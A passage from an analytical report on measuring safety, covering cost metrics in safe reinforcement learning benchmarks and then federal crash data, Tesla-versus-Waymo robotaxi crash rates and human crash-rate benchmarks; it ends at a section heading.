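On PointGoal, CSPO recovered faster and spent fewer epochs over the limit. On the other two tasks, it also recovered faster but spent more epochs over the limit. Even a fast recovery of 3.1 epochs takes about 62 full episodes.

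The average time to safety is seriously flawed because additional short violations lower it. A training run with a single violation of ten epochs has an average of 10. If it also had nine violations of one epoch each, the average would fall to 1.9, although the run would have been over the limit for 19 epochs instead of 10. Algorithms with costs just below the limit are likely to have many short violations, since small fluctuations push them over it. CSPO's final costs on several tasks were between 23 and 25, so short violations may partly explain its fast recovery. The total number of epochs over the limit doesn't have this flaw.

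The violation frequency leaves out the first 30% of training. Eckel and colleagues found that for CPO and TRPO-Lag, the longest unsafe runs usually came in the first third. Leaving out early training may be reasonable when comparing how steadily algorithms behave once they have learned the basics, but someone who trains a real robot can't skip that period.

The frequency and size of violations can also give different impressions of the same improvement. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from control engineering to adjust the multiplier more smoothly. It reports the violation rate, the average size of violations and the average cost during training. The table gives the change from the older PID method to the new one on one task, CarPush, for two underlying algorithms.

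| Underlying algorithm | Violation rate | Size of violations | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62% to 42% (32% lower) | 12.4 to 11.7 (6% lower) | 33.7 to 29.2 (14% lower) |
| DDPG | 52% to 47% (10% lower) | 7.3 to 2.9 (60% lower) | 28.4 to 21.6 (24% lower) |

The new method made violations much rarer but barely smaller with PPO, and did nearly the opposite with DDPG. The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. Each figure is a best case, so the three reductions may not occur together. The full table, which shows all three measures together, is much more useful than the abstract.

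With thousands of episodes per batch, policies A and B would both have an average cost very close to 25 and a cumulative violation near zero, so all measures based on batch averages would barely distinguish them. Evaluators still need to look at single episodes, even if they measure training more carefully.

### Episodes that end early

In some tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. Its cost then stops rising, so failing quickly can look safe. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, robot X, which falls after 40 steps, 20 of them unsafe, has a lower episode cost than robot Y, which completes all 1,000 steps with 30 unsafe ones. Yet 50% of X's steps were unsafe, compared with 3% of Y's.

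| | Robot X | Robot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 40 | 1,000 |
| Cost per episode | 20 | 30 |
| Cost per step | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Cost over 1 million steps | 500,000 | 30,000 |

With a cost limit of 25 per episode, X passes and Y fails, but X is unsafe nearly 17 times as often per step. Cost per step is plainly the better measure here. Cost per episode may be more relevant in other tasks, such as when each episode is one delivery and the customer cares about damage to the parcel. A slow robot could lower its cost per step there just by adding safe steps to every delivery.

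Eckel and colleagues encountered this problem with Hopper, a one-legged robot that can fall. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than the algorithm SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. TRPO-Lag's EMCC was 0.85 and SAC-LB's was 0.76, so they concluded that SAC-LB explored more safely at that stage. That difference is small for three training runs, and TRPO-Lag's larger batches would raise its EMCC even if the two algorithms behaved identically. Over the whole of training, SAC-LB was clearly less safe, with a cost rate of 0.73 per step compared with 0.17 for TRPO-Lag.

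Dividing by episode length can also make EMCC higher for a short episode than for a long one with many more consecutive unsafe steps. A five-step episode with four consecutive unsafe steps scores 0.8, while a 1,000-step episode with 500 consecutive unsafe steps scores 0.5.

A benchmark can assign a cost to the failure itself. In one CRAX task, a two-legged robot has to step around hazards on a path, and Tomilin and colleagues add a cost if it falls. This removes some of the advantage of falling early, but they had to decide how many steps in a hazard are equivalent to a fall. That ratio can't be determined from the data, just as data can't determine how many dented bumpers are equivalent to an injury.

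### The same algorithm in different papers

Different papers can report very different scores for the same algorithm on the same task, which makes their results hard to compare. Three studies tested TRPO-Lag on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25.

| Study | Return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| Eckel and colleagues | −1.6 | 27.1 |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 25.7 | 47 |

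TRPO-Lag looks safe and competent in the first study, useless in the second, and competent but unsafe in the third. The studies differed in their code, settings and length of training, any of which could have contributed. Tetteh and Fleming also tested each policy with its average action instead of a randomly sampled one, which can change how close a robot goes to a hazard. An author who compares a new algorithm with published scores for an old one could find a large improvement or none, depending on which paper the scores came from.

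Results also vary by chance, because training starts from random settings and the same code can succeed or fail. Tomilin and colleagues repeated each training run 20 times to find out how many repetitions a comparison needs. Averaged over tasks, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty, because the first three happened to agree. Three runs are common in this field, and both the EMCC results and most of the tail results are based on three.

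Results from different benchmarks are even harder to compare, since a point of cost may mean different things. In many CRAX navigation tasks, the cost of entering a hazard rises with how far the robot goes in, so a robot at the edge incurs a fraction of a point. In the equivalent Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each step is scored as either safe or unsafe. Both benchmarks use a cost limit of 25, but it permits different behaviour in each. Tomilin and colleagues warn against comparing the scores, even for tasks with the same name.

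### The case for average cost

Average cost has survived these criticisms largely because it is easy to work with. Tomilin and colleagues use a limit on expected total cost because, they say, it is the most widely adopted form of constraint. The expected cost of an episode is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, so a program can estimate it with the same methods it uses for reward. Adding a multiplier then adapts almost any reinforcement learning algorithm to the limit. Controlling the cost of the worst episodes is harder, because a program has to estimate the whole distribution of costs and has few such episodes to learn from.

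Average cost also matches the stated objective. If researchers require an average cost of at most 25 and an algorithm produces policy B, the algorithm has met the requirement. A poor tail score then shows that the researchers should have set a different requirement. It would be unfair to conclude that the algorithm is worse than one trained to control the tail.

Average cost is the right measure when harm grows in proportion to cost. If each point of cost is a gram of pollution, policies A and B release the same amount and do about the same harm. The tail is a better measure when each point is a step spent in a fire, because 500 steps in a row may destroy a robot that could survive 25. The benchmarks don't specify how harm grows with cost because their hazards are abstract shapes.

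The average is also easier to measure because it uses all 100 test episodes, while the average of the worst tenth uses only ten. This difference matters less when test episodes are easy to run, as they usually are in simulation.

A strict enough limit on average cost also limits cost in the worst episodes. The worst tenth can't average more than ten times the overall mean, so if the mean is 2.5, they average at most 25. Tetteh and Fleming found that ordinary multiplier methods produced tail-safe policies on velocity tasks when they set a lower limit during training, although they tried this with only one training run per setting. On navigation tasks with many hazards, none of their stricter constraints made the tail safe, and the robots mostly stopped reaching their goals.

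## Federal crash reports without mileage, 2021 to 2026

The US government's main record of crashes involving driving automation comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named companies to report these crashes, but not how far their vehicles drove. Researchers who train a simulated robot can always calculate its rate of unsafe events because they know how many steps it took, but the crash reports alone don't provide enough information to calculate a rate per mile. Researchers and journalists have therefore either estimated the mileage or looked for comparisons that don't need it.

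### What companies must report

NHTSA sent its original order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), to carmakers, parts suppliers, shuttle operators and technology companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Apple. By May 2026 the list of recipients had 106 names, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Individual drivers and independent dealers do not have to report.

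The order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A vehicle also counts as involved if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. For a crash to count, the automation must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. This window is six times as long as Tesla's, and it covers some crashes in which a human drove for most of those 30 seconds.

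A company must report a crash after hearing of it from any source, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. It can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative.

The reporting criteria are broader for automated driving systems (SAE Levels 3 to 5) than for Level 2 driver assistance. A company must report a crash in which its driverless taxi dents a parked car, but Tesla doesn't have to report one in which a customer's car does the same with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged. Companies' crash counts therefore can't be compared across the two categories.

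### The break in June 2025

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) left the crash criteria essentially unchanged. A second amendment took effect on 15 May 2023 (NHTSA, 2023). The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the crash criteria from 16 June 2025.

| | Original order | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports, both categories | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, tow-away, or involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a strike of a vulnerable road user; tow-aways only for automated driving systems |
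| Deadline for urgent reports | One day | Five days |
| Other crashes, automated driving systems | Any damage at all | Damage expected to exceed $1,000, or less if the vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Other crashes, driver assistance | No report | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

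The main category dropped from the reports is minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi. NHTSA says it wanted to filter out many minor impacts to stationary vehicles because these reports had seldom helped its investigations. But robotaxis are involved in many such crashes. If a fleet reported 100 crashes a year, and 40 were minor impacts from other drivers, its reported count would fall to 60 with no change in how it drives.

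Companies also have to estimate whether the damage will exceed $1,000, which depends partly on the price of parts. A scrape that costs a few hundred dollars to fix on an ordinary car may cost far more on a robotaxi if it breaks an exposed sensor.

Consumer Reports, a product-testing and advocacy organization, objected that the new version removes some reporting without properly addressing underreporting. In 2026 NHTSA declined to change the 30-second window, partly because a change might make trends hard to compare with those under earlier versions. Its damage threshold had already made trends in minor crashes hard to compare.

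### Why raw counts mislead

NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, that companies need not report their fleet size or mileage, so a higher crash count may only reflect a larger fleet. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies also need not say whether their miles involved a human driver.

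Counts for driver assistance also depend on how well a carmaker can detect crashes. Some cars transmit crash data within minutes, while others send nothing, and their makers learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. The carmaker with better data then appears to have more crashes.

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported a monthly record of 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. Twelve such months would produce 2,832 reports, about three-quarters of the 3,704 that NHTSA expects each year from all 43 companies in this category. Tesla's system may be worse than its rivals', but automatic collision reporting and the many miles customers drive with the system also raise its count. The deaths deserve investigation whatever the mileage, but the record is weak evidence that the risk per mile rose.

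The number of reports can also exceed the number of crashes, because under earlier versions of the order a vehicle's manufacturer, software developer and operator might each file a report on the same crash. In its summary report on automated driving systems, NHTSA concluded that the overall number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

These limits are reasonable for the order's purpose, which is to alert investigators to possible defects. An investigator can look into why a car drove into a pole without knowing the fleet's mileage. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The agency declined to add mileage in May 2026, although IIHS and others had asked for it.

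### The mix of crash types

Researchers can study what types of crashes robotaxis have even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the federal reports on automated driving systems with the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. If a certain type makes up 10% of human crashes but only 5% of robotaxi crashes, the ratio of shares is 0.5. Calculating this ratio doesn't require mileage, so the comparison can include every company that files reports.

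Jang first counted the crashes in the files. Keeping only the latest version of each report cut the 3,773 filings to 3,336. Removing reports from car parks and those without verified engagement left 3,031, which described 2,668 separate incidents. Further exclusions reduced the number of incidents to 2,450. Counting each original filing as a crash would have overstated this total by more than half.

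The national sample ended in 2024, so Jang could compare only the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and had to leave out the 1,622 more recent ones. The findings therefore describe older software and smaller fleets than those now on the road.

Federal reports include many bumps that nobody would report to the police. Jang tried five ways of removing them, with very different results.

| Rule for keeping a crash | Incidents kept, of 828 |
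|---|---|
| Evident or worse injury, airbag deployment, or a tow of any vehicle | 243 |
| The same, but counting only tows of the other vehicle | 119 |
| The same, but ignoring tows | 103 |
| A reasonable person would have reported it | 230 |
| A reasonable person would or might have reported it | 295 |

For a sixth comparison, Jang reweighted the human crashes so that their conditions resembled those in which automated vehicles drive. Jang ran each comparison with two definitions of driverless operation, making twelve, and accepted a difference only if it appeared in all of them, which was true for two crash types.

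| Crash type | Share relative to human crashes, broad driverless definition | Strict driverless definition |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle turns across another's path | 0.23 to 0.46 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Single vehicle | 0.19 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.42 |

Turning across another vehicle's path typically means a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. Single-vehicle crashes include running off the road and hitting a pole.

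Jang classified the narratives with a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its labels matched the reports' structured fields on crash type only 74% of the time, so each finding needs its own check. The single-vehicle result is still well supported, because the model correctly labeled every crash that the fields identified as single-vehicle and mislabeled some others as single-vehicle, which made the difference look smaller than it was.

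The result for turning crashes probably holds, but it is less certain because the structured fields can't identify these crashes, so it depends on how the model classified the narratives. Errors could explain the result only if the model had missed more than half of these crashes. Jang also used a deliberately broad count of every collision between motor vehicles in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The ratios were still below 1 in the unweighted comparisons, at 0.57 to 0.82, but they were 1.24 and 1.35 against the reweighted human crashes. Adding crashes with unclear movements raised most of the other ratios above 1.

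Jang also cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that seems to conflict with that result. It found that accidents while turning were 1.98 times as frequent for automated vehicles as for human drivers. Both results could be correct, because the 2024 study compared the odds of an accident in matched conditions and included driver-assistance systems.

### Quasi-induced exposure

The federal data also show which vehicle ran into the other. Quasi-induced exposure is a method that uses this information in place of mileage. It assumes that a driver whose vehicle another driver hits was more or less a random member of the traffic. A group that drives twice as much should then get hit twice as often, so the number of times others hit it can stand in for its exposure:

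striking ratio = crashes in which the group's vehicles hit another ÷ crashes in which another vehicle hit them

Every rear-end crash between two human drivers has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1 for human drivers as a whole. Suppose delivery vans hit the car in front 30 times and are hit from behind 20 times. Their ratio is 1.5, which suggests that they cause 50% more rear-end crashes than their share of traffic would predict.

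In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio stayed between 0.077 and 0.150 under the different rules for which crashes to keep. Without the dominant operator it was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.45.

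Robotaxis may be unusually easy to hit, which would raise the ratio's denominator and make the ratio misleadingly low. Sharp braking, for example, which federal investigators examined in Cruise's cars, makes collisions from behind more likely. If robotaxis got hit twice as often per mile as ordinary cars, the corrected ratio would be about 0.24. They would have to get hit more than eight times as often for the apparent advantage to disappear, which seems very unlikely, so the direction of the result is convincing even if its size is uncertain.

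Jang's reply to this objection is weak. Among vehicles hit from behind, 52% of the driverless ones were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones. Jang takes this as a sign that abrupt braking didn't bias the result. But a car that brakes abruptly may well still be moving when the car behind hits it, so abrupt braking might also produce a lower stationary share.

The pattern reversed in other crash types. In same-direction sideswipes, the driverless vehicle was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. A stationary driverless vehicle may be waiting properly in a queue or blocking a lane, and these figures don't distinguish the two.

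The method also depends on who writes the reports. The structured fields identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other one, but the language model, which read only the operators' narratives, classified only seven of those the same way. Jang concluded that the model's classifications reflected the operators' framing, and so used the structured fields to calculate the main ratio.

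### Three traps in the federal data

Companies record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" in the field for the driver or operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who counts only "None" as driverless gets 456 incidents from 2021 to 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's, so the results describe one company rather than the industry. Adding the remote category gives 576 incidents, 79% of them Waymo's, but a human may have been driving some of the added cars remotely.

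Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which, according to the crash narratives, a remote human was driving. Tesla reported its system as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two of them it did not list a remote operator. None of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote human driving at the time of a crash.

Robotaxi companies often tow cars that could still drive, because a knocked sensor or a company policy can be enough to end a trip. Their tows are therefore a less reliable sign of serious damage than tows usually are. In Jang's full set of incidents, 791 crashes led to a tow of only the automated vehicle, and 159 to a tow of the other vehicle. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and same-direction sideswipes 2.2 times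 as large. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained and the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34.

Empty cars affect the injury figures. About 52% of the driverless vehicles in crashes had nobody inside, compared with 3% of those with a supervising driver.

| Crashes compared | Share with any injury |
|---|---|
| All driverless | 28% |
| Driverless, empty | 14% |
| Driverless, occupied | 44% |
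| Human-driven | 66% |

The gap between driverless and human crashes is 37.5 percentage points overall but only 21.8 for occupied vehicles, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of it. Excluding them is an imperfect correction, because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times. Without it, though, the driving software would get credit for avoiding injuries that didn't happen because the car was empty.

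### What shares cannot show

A crash type's share of all crashes can fall because that type became rarer or because other types became more common. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, including 20 that involve a single vehicle. A robotaxi fleet covering the same distance also has 20 single-vehicle crashes, but other drivers hit its cars more often, so it has 200 crashes in total. Its single-vehicle share is 10%, half the human figure, although its rate of single-vehicle crashes per mile is the same.

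This possibility is especially relevant to vehicles that other drivers often hit. Jang states that the study can't show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers. Jang also notes that studies with mileage have found fewer single-vehicle and intersection crashes per mile for Waymo, which makes the innocent explanation more likely for that company. The federal files lack the mileage needed to confirm it for other companies.

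### Tesla's 14 crashes

Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Eight months later, the Fortune article *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compared the fleet's 14 reported crashes with an estimated 800,000 miles driven. That is one crash per 57,000 miles, an estimate that *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) attributes to the news site Electrek. Tesla's figure for the average American driver is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so Gioino concluded that the robotaxis were four times worse than humans.

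The two figures count different events. Tesla's definition of a minor collision requires a change in speed of at least 8 kilometres an hour (about 5 miles an hour), whereas a federal report may cover even the lightest contact. Gioino describes the five newest crashes. In two, a Tesla backed into a fixed object at 1 or 2 miles an hour, too slowly to meet Tesla's threshold. A third was a collision with a heavy truck at 4 miles an hour, which probably didn't meet it either.

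If only two in five of the 14 crashes met Tesla's definition, the fleet would have had five or six minor collisions, compared with 3.5 expected at the benchmark rate. A fleet with exactly that rate would have six or more such collisions about 14% of the time. The benchmark is also only Tesla's extrapolation from its own cars.

Gioino's second comparison uses a federal estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis look almost nine times worse. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) notes that this estimate covers only police-reported crashes, and suggests that including unreported bumps would raise it to about one per 200,000 miles. The robotaxis would then be 3.5 times worse.

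Even without mileage, the reports show that Tesla's fleet was having different kinds of crashes from the rest of the industry. Gioino's article and an earlier list from Electrek show that at least five of Tesla's 14 crashes were with fixed objects. Jang's structured data identify only 59 such crashes among 2,653 incidents from all operators, or about 2%. The rules since June 2025 drop minor knocks from other drivers but keep minor collisions with poles, which raises the fixed-object share in recent data, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

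### Tesla against Waymo

Another company's federal reports are a better benchmark for Tesla's. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study for insurers, counted 648 Waymo crashes in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that Waymo drove 116 million miles there in that time. Both companies' crashes fall under the third version of the order, so the event definition is the same.

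Waymo's rate is then 5.6 reported crashes per million miles, with a 95% Poisson interval of about 5.2 to 6.0. Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles give 17.5 per million, with an interval of 9.6 to 29.4. Tesla's rate is 3.1 times Waymo's, with an interval of about 1.7 to 5.3 for the ratio, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

| Benchmark | Event counted | Miles per event | Tesla's rate relative to benchmark |
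|---|---|---|---|
| Federal estimate, human drivers | Police-reported crash | 500,000 | 8.8 |
| Tesla's estimate, human drivers | Speed change of 8 km/h or more | 229,000 | 4.0 |
| EVXL's estimate, human drivers | Any crash, reported or not | 200,000 | 3.5 |
| Waymo, four cities | Federal report | 179,000 | 3.1 |
| Waymo, Austin only | Federal report | 98,500 | 1.7 |

The choice of Waymo figure matters as much as the choice of human figure. Electrek compared the Tesla fleet's four crashes in 250,000 miles with 1,267 Waymo crashes in 125 million driverless miles. That gives Waymo a rate of about 10 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the rate in Jang's study. Electrek counted crashes from the whole federal file, which goes back to 2021 and so includes minor collisions that companies no longer report. The count probably also includes crashes with test drivers aboard, although the 125 million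 miles leave out miles driven with them. Tesla's early rate was 1.6 times Waymo's on Electrek's figure and would have been 2.9 times Waymo's on Jang's.

Several differences remain even with a shared event definition. Tesla's cars had monitors who could stop them, while Waymo's miles were driverless. Tesla's crash count would presumably have been higher without the monitors, but nobody outside the company knows how many crashes they prevented. Jang kept every Waymo report with the system verified as engaged. Some of those reports may involve cars with a test driver aboard, and including them would slightly overstate Waymo's driverless rate.

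Tesla's mileage is uncertain. Gioino gives 700,000 miles through November 2025, but Electrek read a Tesla chart as showing about 500,000. Both Fortune articles also describe the total as paid miles. If that total excludes miles driven without a passenger, the denominator is too small, because companies must report crashes involving empty cars too. One empty mile for every two paid ones would raise the total to 1.2 million miles and lower Tesla's rate to 11.7 per million miles, about twice Waymo's.

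Crash rates also varied by city. Waymo had 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. The gap between its Phoenix and Austin rates is larger than the overall gap between Tesla and Waymo. In Austin, where Tesla drove, Waymo had 74 crashes in an estimated 7.29 million miles. Tesla's rate was 1.7 times Waymo's, with an interval of about 0.9 to 3.1, so chance could explain the difference.

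But Jang's mileage for Austin is probably too low. Jang gave the city 6.3% of the miles for the period, which was its share of Waymo's cumulative total in the four cities by December 2025, but service in Austin was growing quickly. Gioino puts Waymo's total there at 6.34 million miles through September. A 6.3% share implies about 10.8 million by December, an increase of 4.4 million in three months. At that pace, Waymo would have driven more than 10 million miles in Austin from October to April.

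Waymo's rate in Austin would then have been at most about 7.2 per million miles. Tesla's would have been at least 2.4 times as high, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 4.3 for that ratio. The evidence still favours Waymo, but the difference could be small or large. Two plausible ways of dividing Waymo's mileage give different answers about whether chance could explain the difference in Austin.

### Counts to September 2026

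Tesla began removing its safety monitors on 22 January 2026. According to Motorhead, it had reported 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to the end of September 2026, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles. The latest Waymo count with a matching mileage estimate is still Jang's, which ends in April.

| Fleet | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
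|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with monitors, to January 2026 | 14 | 0.8 million | 17.5 (9.6 to 29.4) |
| Tesla driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | nearly 2 million | 12 (7.7 to 17.9) |
| Waymo, June 2025 to April 2026 | 648 | 116 million | 5.6 (5.2 to 6.0) |

Tesla's driverless rate is about 2.1 times Waymo's, with an interval of 1.4 to 3.2. This comparison no longer involves monitors, but the problems with cities and estimated mileage remain. Three of the 24 crashes happened while a remote human was driving. Excluding them lowers the rate to about 10.5, which is a fairer estimate for the software. The rate that includes them is more relevant to a passenger or a city council, because the service depended on those remote drivers.

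Motorhead reports that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, and contends that they rose faster than mileage, but Tesla's figures suggest otherwise. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July the company announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles. If both totals are right, the fleet had nine crashes in roughly its first 500,000 miles and 15 in the next 1.5 million. The rate per mile apparently fell by about half even as the monthly count rose, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

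The same announcement claimed "zero notable incidents" while the fleet was generating about three federal crash reports a month. Tesla's claim depends on what counts as "notable". Even if the fleet had no notable incidents in 380,000 miles, the underlying rate could be as high as one per 127,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

Some accounts count only the crashes a robotaxi caused. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, covers two federal reports from mid-June to mid-July. In both, a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla. Blame matters, but the same rule would also remove many of Waymo's crashes, so applying it only to Tesla would make any comparison between the companies meaningless.

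Crash counts for a new vehicle can also mix service with testing. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months of service of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of these happened on driverless robotaxi trips, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver. A crash rate for the taxi service should therefore include only the four crashes on robotaxi trips and divide them by the miles driven in service.

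## Matching driverless and human crash rates, 2023 to 2026

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel, so researchers can use its federal crash reports to calculate a crash rate per mile. A comparable human rate is harder to produce. Studies from 2023 to 2026 agree that Waymo's driverless cars have fewer injury crashes and fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The published reductions vary from 55% to 95%, mostly because the researchers counted different events.

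### Building a human benchmark

In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, started with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for 2022. The table gives their human crash rates per million miles after each adjustment, using Maricopa County for Phoenix.

| What the human rate counts | United States | Phoenix | San Francisco |
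|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Vehicles in those crashes | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Passenger vehicles on surface streets | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| The same, with unreported crashes added (60% of property-damage crashes) | 8.9 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| The same, with unreported crashes added (84% of property-damage crashes) | 19.8 | 21.0 | 17.6 |

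The American figure is more than ten times higher in the bottom row than in the top row. A fleet with four crashes per million miles would look twice as dangerous as human drivers by the top row's figure and 80% safer by the bottom row's.

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes corrects a mistake that Scanlon and colleagues found in five earlier papers. A robotaxi company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.78 vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles understates the human crash rate by 44%.

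The next two adjustments match the human data to Waymo's vehicles and roads. Its robotaxis are passenger cars, and during the early studies they carried no riders on freeways. Excluding freeways raises the human crash rate by 19% nationally and by 33% in San Francisco.

The last adjustment, for crashes that nobody reports to the police, is the least certain. The formula is simple:

corrected rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

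Tesla cites a federal estimate that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, based on a telephone survey, insurance records and police data. Correcting for unreported crashes multiplies the reported rates by 2.5 and about 1.5. (One answer on Waymo's safety page gives the first share as 69.7%, which would make the multiplier 3.3.) An older estimate from SHRP 2, a study that recorded volunteers in their own cars, put the property-damage share at 84%, for a multiplier of 6.25. Neither estimate has a clear minimum for what counts as damage, so Scanlon and colleagues recommend comparing airbag deployments and serious injuries, which people report more reliably. Even so, San Francisco's health department checked hospital records and found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants with severe injuries.

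California's data have a further gap because police forces don't have to report crashes without injuries to the state. In San Francisco, 68% of the vehicles in the surface-street benchmark were in injury crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix. San Francisco's crashes are unlikely to be so much more harmful than Phoenix's, so the state database is probably missing many minor ones. If so, any benchmark for the city that includes minor crashes makes its human drivers look safer than they are.

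Waymo later added a correction for location within each city. Robotaxis go where customers want them, often in dense districts with more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each district's human crash rate by the miles Waymo drives there. In San Francisco, the human rate for injury crashes is 5.82 per million miles in the county-wide benchmark and 6.71 on Waymo's page. Crash rates also vary by time of day, but official mileage is an annual average, so nobody can weight the human rate by hour.

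### Waymo's studies at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) compared crash rates over Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, through October 2023, with the human benchmarks. Three-quarters of those miles were in Phoenix and nearly all the rest in San Francisco, so they weighted the human rates to match that mix.

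| Event | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 15 | 2.1 | 4.68 | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.78) |
| Injury crash, human rate corrected for underreporting | 4 | 0.6 | 2.80 | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.56) |
| Injury crash, human rate uncorrected | 4 | 0.6 | 1.91 | 0.29 (0.06 to 0.82) |

The headline results were 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the injury reduction would have been 71%. Both results are based on very few crashes. Waymo (2023) first announced the reductions as 57% and 85%. One crash would be enough to change the injury figure from 85% to 80%, because three injury crashes over this distance would be 85% below the corrected human rate and four would be 80% below it.

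By January 2025 the fleet had driven 56.7 million driverless miles, enough to study rarer events. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmarks. According to Scanlon and colleagues, a fleet needs about 240 million miles for a good chance of detecting a 50% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but only 56 million to detect a 90% reduction. The study could reach a conclusion about serious injuries at this mileage because the difference was very large.

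The 2025 study also divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 87% to 99%). This fits the small share of turning crashes that Jang found. Kusano and colleagues found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse, but this is weak evidence for the rarer types, which had too few crashes to detect a moderately higher rate.

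Outside commentators could follow Waymo's arithmetic using its published data. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that Waymo had 13 airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, and that Waymo estimated human drivers would have had 78 over the same distance.

### Ride-hail drivers and insurance claims

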